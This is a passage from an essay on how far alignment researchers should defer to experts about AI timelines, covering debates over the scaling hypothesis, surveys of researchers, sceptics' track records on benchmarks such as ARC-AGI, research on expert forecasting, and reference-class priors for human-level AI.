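In 2020, Branwen defended the strong scaling hypothesis, the idea that once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, they can simply train larger and larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will follow. He thought that OpenAI was acting on this idea and that Google Brain and DeepMind didn't believe it.

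Others had looked at the same models and expected much less. A 2021 LessWrong post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that future models would be useful but wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. The writer expected them to remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning and thought little would come of it.

The best evidence about mainstream opinion at the time is a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked whether scaled-up versions of established techniques, given any resources that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17% of respondents agreed, but respondents' average guess of how many would agree was 47%. This was the largest gap between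 real and predicted opinion in the survey.

The sample had some weaknesses. The 327 valid respondents were about 5% of active researchers in the field, 58% of them worked in the United States, and more than a third had heard about the survey on Twitter. But a bias towards Twitter users can't easily explain why the respondents misjudged each other's views so badly. Anyone who deferred to what most researchers seemed to think about scaling would have adopted a view that few of them held.

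Branwen had noticed this too. While the survey was running, he wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that scaling was "still a minority paradigm" and complained that its opponents wrongly believed they were the minority.

The 17% figure is easy to over-interpret, because the statement covered "practically any important problem". A researcher could reject it and still expect a great deal from scaling, and 57% of respondents agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI. Other answers look worse in hindsight. Half thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and 51% thought that some would require strong assumptions designed by experts. Nobody can refute either claim until every important problem is solved, but the leading language models have made enormous progress with very little explicit linguistic structure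 and few strong expert-designed assumptions.

In November 2024, news reports suggested that scaling had stopped working. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had been one of the strongest believers in scaling, told Reuters that the gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, had levelled off. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it was a fairly modest improvement for a very expensive model.

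The reports were therefore roughly right about what companies were then getting from larger pretraining runs. But AI progress was not stalling, as many readers took the reports to mean. OpenAI had already released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and the time horizons that METR measures grew faster in 2025 than they had before.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for a March 2025 report (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Among those who answered questions about reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic.

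The survey had 475 respondents, but they chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions about reasoning and only 31% answered those about robots and other physical AI, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people. The respondents were mostly academics, and a fifth were students.

Some people who take the risks of AI seriously are also sceptical about scaling. In *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions "Into a Dead End"*, Landymore quotes Stuart Russell, one of the best-known academics in AI safety, who thought the vast investment in scaling was misplaced.

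### Three sceptics' predictions

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves the objects on it. He said that no text explains this. ChatGPT came out that November, and language models were soon answering questions about such situations correctly.

In 2023, LeCun offered a more general argument that uses almost the same arithmetic as the table above. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 1%, a 1,000-token answer has about a 0.004% chance of staying on course. But this formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Reasoning models now write thousands of tokens on a hard problem, often notice their errors, and still reach the right answer.

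LeCun's most precise forecast is still unresolved. In January 2025, he predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use language models of the current kind as the central component of an AI system.

The title of cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's March 2022 article, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", was a poor prediction of the following year's progress. A year later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored 67% on OpenAI's Python test, compared with 48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI also estimated that GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam and GPT-4 in about the top tenth.

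Marcus's more specific forecasts were better. In December 2022, he predicted that GPT-4 would still make things up and reason unreliably. OpenAI confirmed both in its report when it released the model. He also predicted that people wouldn't be able to connect its output reliably to other software. Developers were soon doing this routinely, though not always reliably. For 2024, he expected several models at GPT-4's level but no massive advance. That was nearly right until OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model on 20 December.

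François Chollet made his scepticism much easier to test by building benchmarks. In 2019 he published the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. In each one, a system sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another and has to work out the rule. He wanted to measure how well a system learns something new, which he thought language models did badly. In June 2024, he called language models an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI.

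For years the results supported Chollet. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and four years later GPT-4o scored about 5%. Then in December 2024 o3 scored 76%. Chollet called this a surprising and important advance, but predicted that o3 would score below 30% on the harder test he was preparing. In May 2025, he and his colleagues reported that o3 scored about 3% on that test, ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-2 didn't stay hard for long. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored about 72% on it, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Memorised answers probably don't explain the score, though they are hard to rule out completely. The organisation that runs the tests reports top scores only on unpublished puzzles, but companies' servers have processed one of its two unpublished sets, so some puzzles could have leaked (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

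ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. In spring 2026, the best models failed at them almost completely. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that let it use OpenAI's method of keeping track of earlier reasoning.

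ARC Prize had also expected AI to need more actions than people, even in games it could finish. With OpenAI's method, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

Chollet therefore had a good record of judging what current models couldn't do, but a poor one of predicting how long that would last. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 roughly a year, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

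### Was it really scaling?

Sceptics can reply that these results didn't come from scaling alone. Since 2024, companies have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. They also let models reason for longer and use tools such as search and code. If Marcus or Chollet said that larger language models weren't enough, a success that needed these additions doesn't prove them wrong.

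The ARC results support this reply. In the four years from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only to about 5%, and the big improvement came with a reasoning model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now puts plain language models and reasoning systems in separate categories. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 also differ by 37 percentage points, although the underlying model is the same. It scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including the lowest, when it used OpenAI's method of preserving the model's earlier work, and between 17.5% and 62.7% without that method.

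The reply is weaker for earlier progress. OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining and that the reinforcement learning it used at the time made little difference. Anyone who said in 2021 or 2022 that larger models wouldn't be much more capable than GPT-3 was already wrong before reasoning models existed.

This argument also works better against a narrow version of the scaling hypothesis than against Branwen's. In 2020, he was already asking whether companies would combine a much larger model with reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks, including coding, which is roughly what they did. Since reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also improve with more computation, a believer in scaling can fairly count them as scaling. The risk is that people then use the word for any method that worked.

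The 2025 survey is a different case because it asked about "current AI approaches". By then o1 and o3 existed, so the question arguably covered reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Respondents who thought current approaches wouldn't lead to AGI therefore can't explain later progress by saying that companies added these methods after the survey. They may still be right, since nobody has shown that AGI exists.

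Outsiders can't say exactly how much pretraining and later additions each contributed, because OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size or training compute, and leading companies have mostly remained secretive. But the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is good evidence that pretraining helped, and the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 is good evidence that what companies added later did too.

### Deferring about methods and deferring about dates

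Some claims about methods, such as OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss, concern what happens within the range researchers have measured or a little beyond it. On these claims, an alignment researcher without similar data has good reason to defer to people who have run the experiments.

Other claims are about what a method will never do at a scale nobody has tried. Most NLP researchers had much less of an advantage on these. Nearly three quarters of those surveyed were academics, few of whom could train the largest models, and Branwen could read the published loss curves too. This is only one case, and people remember him partly because he was right. Still, it shows that a well-informed outsider could reasonably disagree with most of the field on this question.

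Branwen was right about the method but wrong about some of what depended on it. In 2022, he predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their best models. ChatGPT came out six months later and its rivals followed. He later called that prediction his most important wrong one.

A belief about whether current methods are enough also doesn't determine when HLMI will arrive. Suppose the researcher choosing between her two projects gives a 50% chance that scaling current methods is enough. She puts the chance of HLMI by 2031 at 80% if it is and 20% if it isn't, which produces her overall forecast of 50%. If, because of the AAAI survey, she lowers the chance that scaling is enough to 20%, her forecast for 2031 falls to 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20%, or 32%.

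If she had instead started with 60% and 40% for the two cases, because she expects companies to find any missing ingredient quickly, the same change would lower her forecast only to 44%. The survey gives her a reason to doubt that scaling is enough, but no estimate of how long it would take to find a missing ingredient. Reasoning models are an example of such an ingredient, and OpenAI was already selling one before newspapers reported that pretraining had slowed.

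## Does expertise in building AI bring skill at forecasting it?

Machine-learning researchers know far more about AI than most superforecasters do, yet both groups underestimated progress in mathematics and code. Understanding how something works doesn't always help people predict it. Seismologists know why earthquakes happen but can't say when the next one will strike. Weather forecasters, however, are among the best-calibrated professionals, at least when forecasting a few days ahead. Alignment researchers need forecasts from ML researchers on questions ranging from next month's training run to the arrival of human-level AI, and experience may help much more with some than with others.

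### When experience produces skill

The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders, who often choose a good plan without comparing it with any other. Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. They expected to disagree about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed on when people should trust it.

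"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that skill requires long practice with quick, clear feedback in a regular environment, where the available cues have a stable relationship to what happens next. Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both, and some of them could tell that an infant had a dangerous infection before the blood tests did. Stock pickers lack a regular environment, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it. An environment can be regular and still involve chance, as in poker, where good players still lose hands.

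Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has this kind of skill. Kahneman still felt that he understood each candidate even after he learned that his predictions had failed.

*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) had already argued that researchers should look at the task as well as the expert. Shanteau found that experienced livestock judges, astronomers, accountants and insurance analysts performed well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be very good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud.

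Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the norm. It encourages overconfidence, because professionals get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements but very little on their long-term ones, and success with short-term judgements can make them feel sure of their long-term ones.

This theory is about intuition, so it doesn't rule out that someone with no practice could forecast well using an explicit model. But the ESPAI takes about 15 minutes and covers many subjects, so respondents' answers must be close to intuition unless they had worked out a date beforehand.

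### What political experts could predict

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasting, collecting about 28,000 predictions from some 280 economists, political scientists, journalists and other professionals. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Gardner and Tetlock estimate that knowing more than an attentive reader of a good newspaper adds very little to accuracy.

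The experts who drew on many kinds of evidence and readily admitted uncertainty had some insight, while those who applied one big idea everywhere did worse than chance. Qualifications and access to classified information made no difference to their accuracy.

Tetlock has resisted interpretations of his research such as Kahneman and Klein's conclusion that long-term political forecasting is impossible. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) notes that his original study had no data on forecasts more than five years ahead, and scores some he collected in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would become nuclear powers, but not at predicting changes to national borders. On topics where expertise hadn't helped in the short run, accuracy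 also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead.

The study was small, and Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly so that the forecasters would have a reasonable chance. Still, it shows that experts can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead, and it suggests first checking whether their knowledge helps over shorter periods. AI experts narrowly pass that check, since they beat the superforecasters on the AI questions in the persuasion tournament.

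Some of the things AI depends on change slowly, even though AI itself doesn't. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, and Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power are useful for forecasting because they follow from the economics of hardware. But most specialists in those trends are engineers and economists, and few of them publish at machine-learning conferences.

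### One researcher, three forecasts

An ML researcher might predict the loss of next month's training run, the best score on a coding benchmark a year from now, and the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

A researcher who regularly trains models deserves a lot of trust when she predicts their loss. Loss falls along a regular curve, and she can train many small models in a month and quickly learn from each how far off she was. But only people who do such runs have this skill. Many university researchers have never trained a model anywhere near the size of the leading ones, so they have had much less practice at judging what happens at that scale.

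The conditions for predicting the benchmark score are mixed. The result will be clear and will arrive within a year, but it depends partly on when companies release their models and whether somebody invents a new method. The researcher also learns little from the result unless she wrote down a forecast. A weather forecaster who makes one forecast a day can check 365 forecasts a year. An ML researcher who writes down ten benchmark forecasts a year would need more than 36 years to check as many, and by then those benchmarks would no longer be in use.

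A simple trend line may forecast AI progress as well as a machine-learning researcher does. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' judgements with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and the professionals in eight, with no difference in the other 65. Rules have an advantage when cues are weak because they apply the cues consistently. But rules stop working when conditions change, as happened to anyone who extended the slow early trend on MATH. A researcher's best chance of beating the trend line is to know about a new method before it affects the scores.

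A machine-learning researcher's experience cannot have trained her to predict HLMI. It has never happened, so forecasters have learned only that the predicted dates that have passed were too early. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) compared the task with Shanteau's list of features that help experts perform well. They found that only one was clearly present, that people expect some errors.

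They also suggested that forecasters could improve their chances by breaking the problem into parts, building models and making interim predictions that people can check. Forecasters who use METR's time horizons or estimate future computing budgets are following this advice. They can get feedback on each part, but they still have to guess how the parts add up to HLMI.

### Old predictions of human-level AI

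Armstrong and Sotala also examined a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level AI. The dates often differed by 50 years or more. Of the 62 predictions they labelled "expert", 21 put human-level AI 16–25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they labelled "non-expert". Fifteen of the 95 had already failed, and the time spans in those followed much the same pattern.

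A cynical explanation for predicting AI in about 20 years is that such a date makes the predictor's work seem important, with little risk that they will have to answer for the prediction. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the data gave no support to another popular suspicion, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

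People often cite Armstrong and Sotala's paper for its finding that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. That finding rests on a spreadsheet error, which Katja Grace explained in 2016 in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* The column that supposedly identified experts recorded how someone had reached a prediction, and "expert authority" was one of the options. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made a mistake.

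Armstrong then compared four groups of people, using an edited version of the same data.

| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse", but futurists and researchers working on AGI tended to give early dates, other AI researchers gave later ones, and everyone else gave the latest. These differences don't show which group was most accurate, since experts can disagree with the public and still be wrong.

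Decades ago, people were already predicting that AI was about 20 years away, which is a better reason for suspicion. The ESPAI's 2023 date for HLMI was 24 years away, and in 2026 the LEAP experts' median year for AGI was also 24 years away. But ESPAI respondents in 2016 had expected to wait 45 years. If the expected wait keeps shrinking, it will be about 20 years at some point, so the current dates alone can't show that researchers are repeating the old habit.

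### How much have researchers thought about it?

In the 2023 ESPAI, only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This was the highest option, and its example was "This has been a particular interest of mine".

AI Impacts uses this figure to argue that people from the AI safety community can't have made up much of the sample. The argument is good, but the figure also means that about nine in ten respondents did not have a particular interest in the subject. The question was about social impacts rather than dates, but it seems unlikely that many people have spent years thinking about when such machines will arrive and very little about what they will do to society.

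A 2025 survey led by Severin Field, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about ideas from AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The experts least concerned about catastrophic risks were also the least familiar with such ideas.

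That could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or that people who already worry seek out the arguments. Either way, it matters more for deference about danger than about timelines, since an engineer who has never heard of instrumental convergence may still have an excellent sense of how fast coding agents are improving.

### Is there a field to defer to?

If building AI and forecasting it are different skills, perhaps an alignment researcher should look for specialists in forecasting AI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Timelines: Where the Arguments, and the "Experts," Stand* (2021) that there was no established field of them. In his view, there was therefore no expert consensus for or against claims that transformative AI might arrive within decades.

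This is less true than it was. The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* describes the institute's panels and its work on rewarding honesty in forecasts that nobody can score for decades. METR and Epoch AI collect measurements for forecasters to use. Academic journals have also published some of the research. Tetlock's list of publications (2025) includes a paper in the *International Journal of Forecasting* on the persuasion tournament and one in *Risk Analysis* on whether people who disagree about AI risk change their minds after structured debate.

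However, journals and panels don't make forecasters reliable. Sarma and colleagues call the methods immature and say that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check calibration and lacks independent tests of its most influential models. Some people now have records worth consulting on next year's benchmarks, but Karnofsky's claim still seems right for HLMI.

The lack of an established field of AI forecasting is sometimes a reason to ignore the ML majority, but it is then equally a reason to ignore the safety community. The researcher choosing between monitoring tools and a theory of goals can't consistently dismiss the survey because its respondents aren't forecasting specialists and then treat the AI Futures Project as the recognised authority.

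### Five ways to choose between experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to choose between experts who disagree on a subject the layperson can't judge directly: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. An alignment researcher knows much more about AI than a layperson does, but she can use the same evidence.

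The safety community does better on arguments. Cotra and the AI Futures Project published detailed models and have revised them in public, while the ESPAI mostly provides numbers. A layperson who can't follow a technical dispute may still notice when one side answers every objection and the other doesn't. But Goldman warns that fluent debaters can look better informed than they are. Most ML researchers have also never joined this debate, which doesn't show that they would lose it.

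Mainstream ML opinion has more people behind it, but Goldman shows that numbers count only if the opinions are at least partly independent. Suppose the researcher gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. She then hears from an expert who is twice as likely to say "it won't" when that is true as when it is false. If the expert says it won't, she should move to odds of two to one, or 67%, that it won't. A second, equally reliable expert who reached the same conclusion independently would move her to four to one, or 80%. If the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, she should stay at 67%.

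Most real experts are somewhere in between. A second expert's opinion adds information if they are more likely to agree with the first expert when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If those chances are 90% and 60%, agreement multiplies the odds that the first expert is right by 1.5, raising them from two to one to three to one, or a 75% probability.

The survey's respondents work in many countries and subfields, so their opinions are probably more independent than those of people who read the same few blogs. But they are far from fully independent. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and many respondents may have changed their forecast dates because of it.

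ML researchers have better credentials in AI than superforecasters, who are chosen for their record of accurate forecasts. But a doctorate or a conference paper shows that someone can do research, and earning one doesn't test their forecasting.

Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence. Only a specialist can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about eclipses. Laypeople can check benchmark forecasts in the same way, but much sooner, and in the persuasion tournament AI experts made more accurate ones than superforecasters did. Track records don't yet show whether the ML majority or the safety community forecasts better, because the two have rarely answered the same questions.

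### Who joins, and what they gain

Goldman illustrates how interests can affect experts with a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. Such a gap can arise without anyone lying, because interests can influence which questions people ask and how they interpret the answers.

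A group can also be biased because of who chose to join it, even if none of its members has a motive for bias. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to go into AI, and more likely still to work on AGI. In the data Armstrong and Sotala used, the median AGI researcher's date for human-level AI was about two decades earlier than that of the median AI researcher outside AGI. The article suggests that public predictions may therefore be decades too early, though it notes that real expertise could also explain the difference.

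This bias is probably weaker among ML researchers now. Most of those predictions date from when AI was a small field, and it is now a well-paid career that attracts people with varied views about the future. The researchers also expected progress in mathematics and code to come later than it did. Optimism may still affect their dates for HLMI, but the old data don't justify adding two decades to the survey's answer.

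Self-selection can also produce apparent agreement within the safety community. Suppose that, in a group of 1,000 equally well-informed students, 200 expect HLMI within ten years. If 10% of those 200 and only 1% of the other 800 go into AI safety, the field gains 20 people with short timelines and eight with longer ones. About 71% of the recruits expect HLMI within ten years, compared with 20% of the students, although nobody has learned anything new. The recruits' agreement is therefore weak evidence for short timelines, even if each of them has good reasons for their view.

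Safety researchers also have a professional interest in short timelines, which make their work seem more urgent and may help them raise money. Tetlock and colleagues expected a similar bias among specialists in nuclear proliferation, who might overestimate the danger because it made their subject important. They still expected the specialists to keep some of their advantage over generalists, and the specialists did forecast better. A plausible motive for bias is a reason to give someone's forecast less weight, but not to ignore it.

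The other groups have biases too. University researchers who can't afford huge training runs have reason to hope that new ideas matter more than scale. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions, where predicting little change often works, and they may carry that habit over to AI, where it doesn't.

Employees of the leading AI companies see unreleased models, but many of them also hold shares in their employers. It isn't always obvious which way that would bias their forecasts. A company trying to impress investors may exaggerate how fast AI is improving, but one worried about regulation may downplay it.

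Insiders also disagree with one another. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

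The two statements may be compatible. If research is getting harder about as fast as AI is getting more helpful, AI could be responsible for much of the progress without making it any faster. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking of newer models. But it would not be surprising if people at the company disagreed, since Sarma and colleagues observe that even people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions about timelines. An outsider deferring to Google DeepMind would have concluded in October that AI was not yet speeding up its research, but could easily have concluded by the end of November that it was.

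## Can past cases guide forecasts of something that has never happened?

An alignment researcher who can't decide which forecaster to trust could instead look at how long similar things have taken. Kahneman and Lovallo recommended this approach, called the outside view, because people make predictable mistakes about their own plans. In one of their examples, Kahneman joined a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum on decision-making. Everyone on the team, including its curriculum expert, expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and he rated this team slightly below average. He had already known this when he made his own estimate. The team continued with the project and took eight years.

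Planners picture the steps that lead to success and overlook the many small things that could go wrong. The record of past teams already includes the delays those things cause. But the expert could think of several teams that had done much the same job, and nobody can do that for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

### One event, many classes

A 50-year-old Englishman who smokes and runs marathons belongs to several groups with different death rates, and his estimated chance of dying this year depends on which group is used. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that all the main accounts of probability face some version of it, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. His solution is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. The man has one chance of dying given that he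 smokes and another given that he runs, and there may be no further probability that is simply his. An insurer would still have to choose which probability to use when setting his premium.

The insurer can at least look for data on smokers who run marathons, but the reference classes available for human-level AI resemble it much less closely. Davidson (2021) tried several of them to forecast AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost.

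One reference class is research programmes with a stated goal. Davidson listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, in a median of 75 years. AI research began in 1956, so 75 years would end in 2031, which is also the date favoured by the researcher choosing between monitoring tools and a theory of goals. But Davidson listed only successes, and his conservative estimate, which allows for this, is a 25% chance of AGI within the first 100 years of research.

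AGI is also one of many technologies that people predict will be transformative. Davidson supposed that scientists were working on ten of these in 2020 and expected fewer than 0.5 of them on average to arrive in the next decade, which gives each an average chance of less than 1 in 200 per year. Anyone whose method gives AGI a high probability should check what probability the same method gives fusion power.

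A third possibility is to treat human-level AI as another jump in economic growth. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson divided human history into eras of hunting, farming and industry, with the economy growing roughly a hundred times as fast in each era as in the one before. Two jumps in about 10,000 years is one per 5,000 years, which gives less than a 0.5% chance of another by 2050. But Hanson measured each era by how much the economy grew rather than how long the era lasted. Each era multiplied world output by a few hundred, and he thought this weakly suggested another jump within a century. Davidson also used technological progress instead of years as the measure, and got an upper limit of 1 in 130 for the first year of AI research. Depending on the measure, the same two jumps can therefore support annual rates that differ by a factor of nearly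 40.

### Davidson's calculation

Davidson's method turns a judgement about such classes into a forecast. It starts with the chance that someone in 1956 should have given to AGI in the first year of research, and lowers that chance with every year of failure. If the initial chance was 1/N and n years have failed, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (N + n/v)

where v controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. A smaller v means a faster fall, and Davidson usually sets it to 1.

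With N = 2 and v = 1, this is the rule Laplace proposed for estimating the chance of an event from its record alone. It gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving between 2021 and 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 there was a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, which nobody familiar with how research goes should have believed.

Davidson's preferred value for N is 300. After 64 failed years, the chance for 2021 is 1/364. The denominator then rises by one with each further failure, so the chance that all 16 years up to 2036 fail is

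363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

or 95.8%, because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

| Chance given to the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

The forecast depends most on the initial chance, and Davidson calls his arguments for it "fairly weak". The 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, so the model gives little support to people who dismiss AGI because researchers have been promising it for decades.

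The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. When Davidson counted researchers' working years instead of calendar years, his central estimate rose from 4% to 8%, and when he counted increases in computing power it rose to 15%. Research effort and computing power were both growing quickly, so the years up to 2036 would contain many more attempts than an average past period of the same length. After weighing the versions, he settled on 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

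One reader of Epoch AI's visual guide *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) commented that the method was useless because there was no clear-cut "first trial" to which anyone could give a probability. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because saying 1 in 300 for the first year amounts to saying 25% for the first 100 years, and people can have a reasonable opinion about the second number without deciding what counted as the first trial in 1956.

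A more serious limitation, which Davidson acknowledges, is that the model ignores how capable AI systems already are. With N = 300 and failures up to the end of 2026, the chance of AGI by the end of 2031 is 1.3%. The researcher puts the chance of HLMI by then at 50%, and HLMI includes physical work. To get from 1.3% to 50%, she needs evidence about 74 times as likely if HLMI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Starting from 15%, she would need a factor of less than six. Today's systems are evidence of this kind, but disagreements about timelines are mostly about how strong it is.

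### A million dollars for a proof

A forecast about mathematics offers a rare test of reference classes. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In August and September of that year, 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the others or substantially help to. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median estimates of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

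One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year. If that rate stays constant, the chance of at least one more solution within t years is 1 − e^(−0.04t), or about 9%, 19% and 46% for the same three dates. These figures cover solutions by anyone, with or without AI. The experts gave AI about the same chances for 2027 and 2030.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, rejected this base rate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he points out that the problems were about 100 years old on average, so counting from 2000 understates how long they had gone unsolved. Seven problems at 100 years each give one solution in 700 problem-years. AI Impacts used a different reference class and found that a notable unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. The following comparison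 applies these two rates to the six open problems.

| Basis for the forecast | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize problems since 2000 | 9% | 19% | 46% |
| Notable conjectures | 8% | 17% | 42% |
| Prize problems since mathematicians first posed them | 2% | 4% | 12% |
| Median expert, with AI involved | 10% | 20% | 60% |

Mayland's correction goes too far. The institute chose problems that were still open in 2000, so none of them could have been solved earlier. Fermat's Last Theorem might have made the list if Andrew Wiles hadn't proved it in the 1990s. A class that counts the years before 2000 but leaves out the problems solved in those years will always make solutions look too rare.

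A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Experts with low forecasts tended to ignore this or to distrust company announcements. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from making a serious contribution to the problems.

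The forecasters also drew different conclusions from AI's gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad. The optimists expected rapid progress to continue because a computer can check mathematics and use the results for training. One mathematician replied that Olympiad contestants spend an afternoon on problems that known techniques can solve, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Several sceptics thought AI would need an entirely new architecture to invent concepts. Forecasters who gave low probabilities often mentioned that only one Millennium problem had been solved in 25 years, while those who gave high probabilities mostly ignored base rates or argued that AI made them irrelevant.

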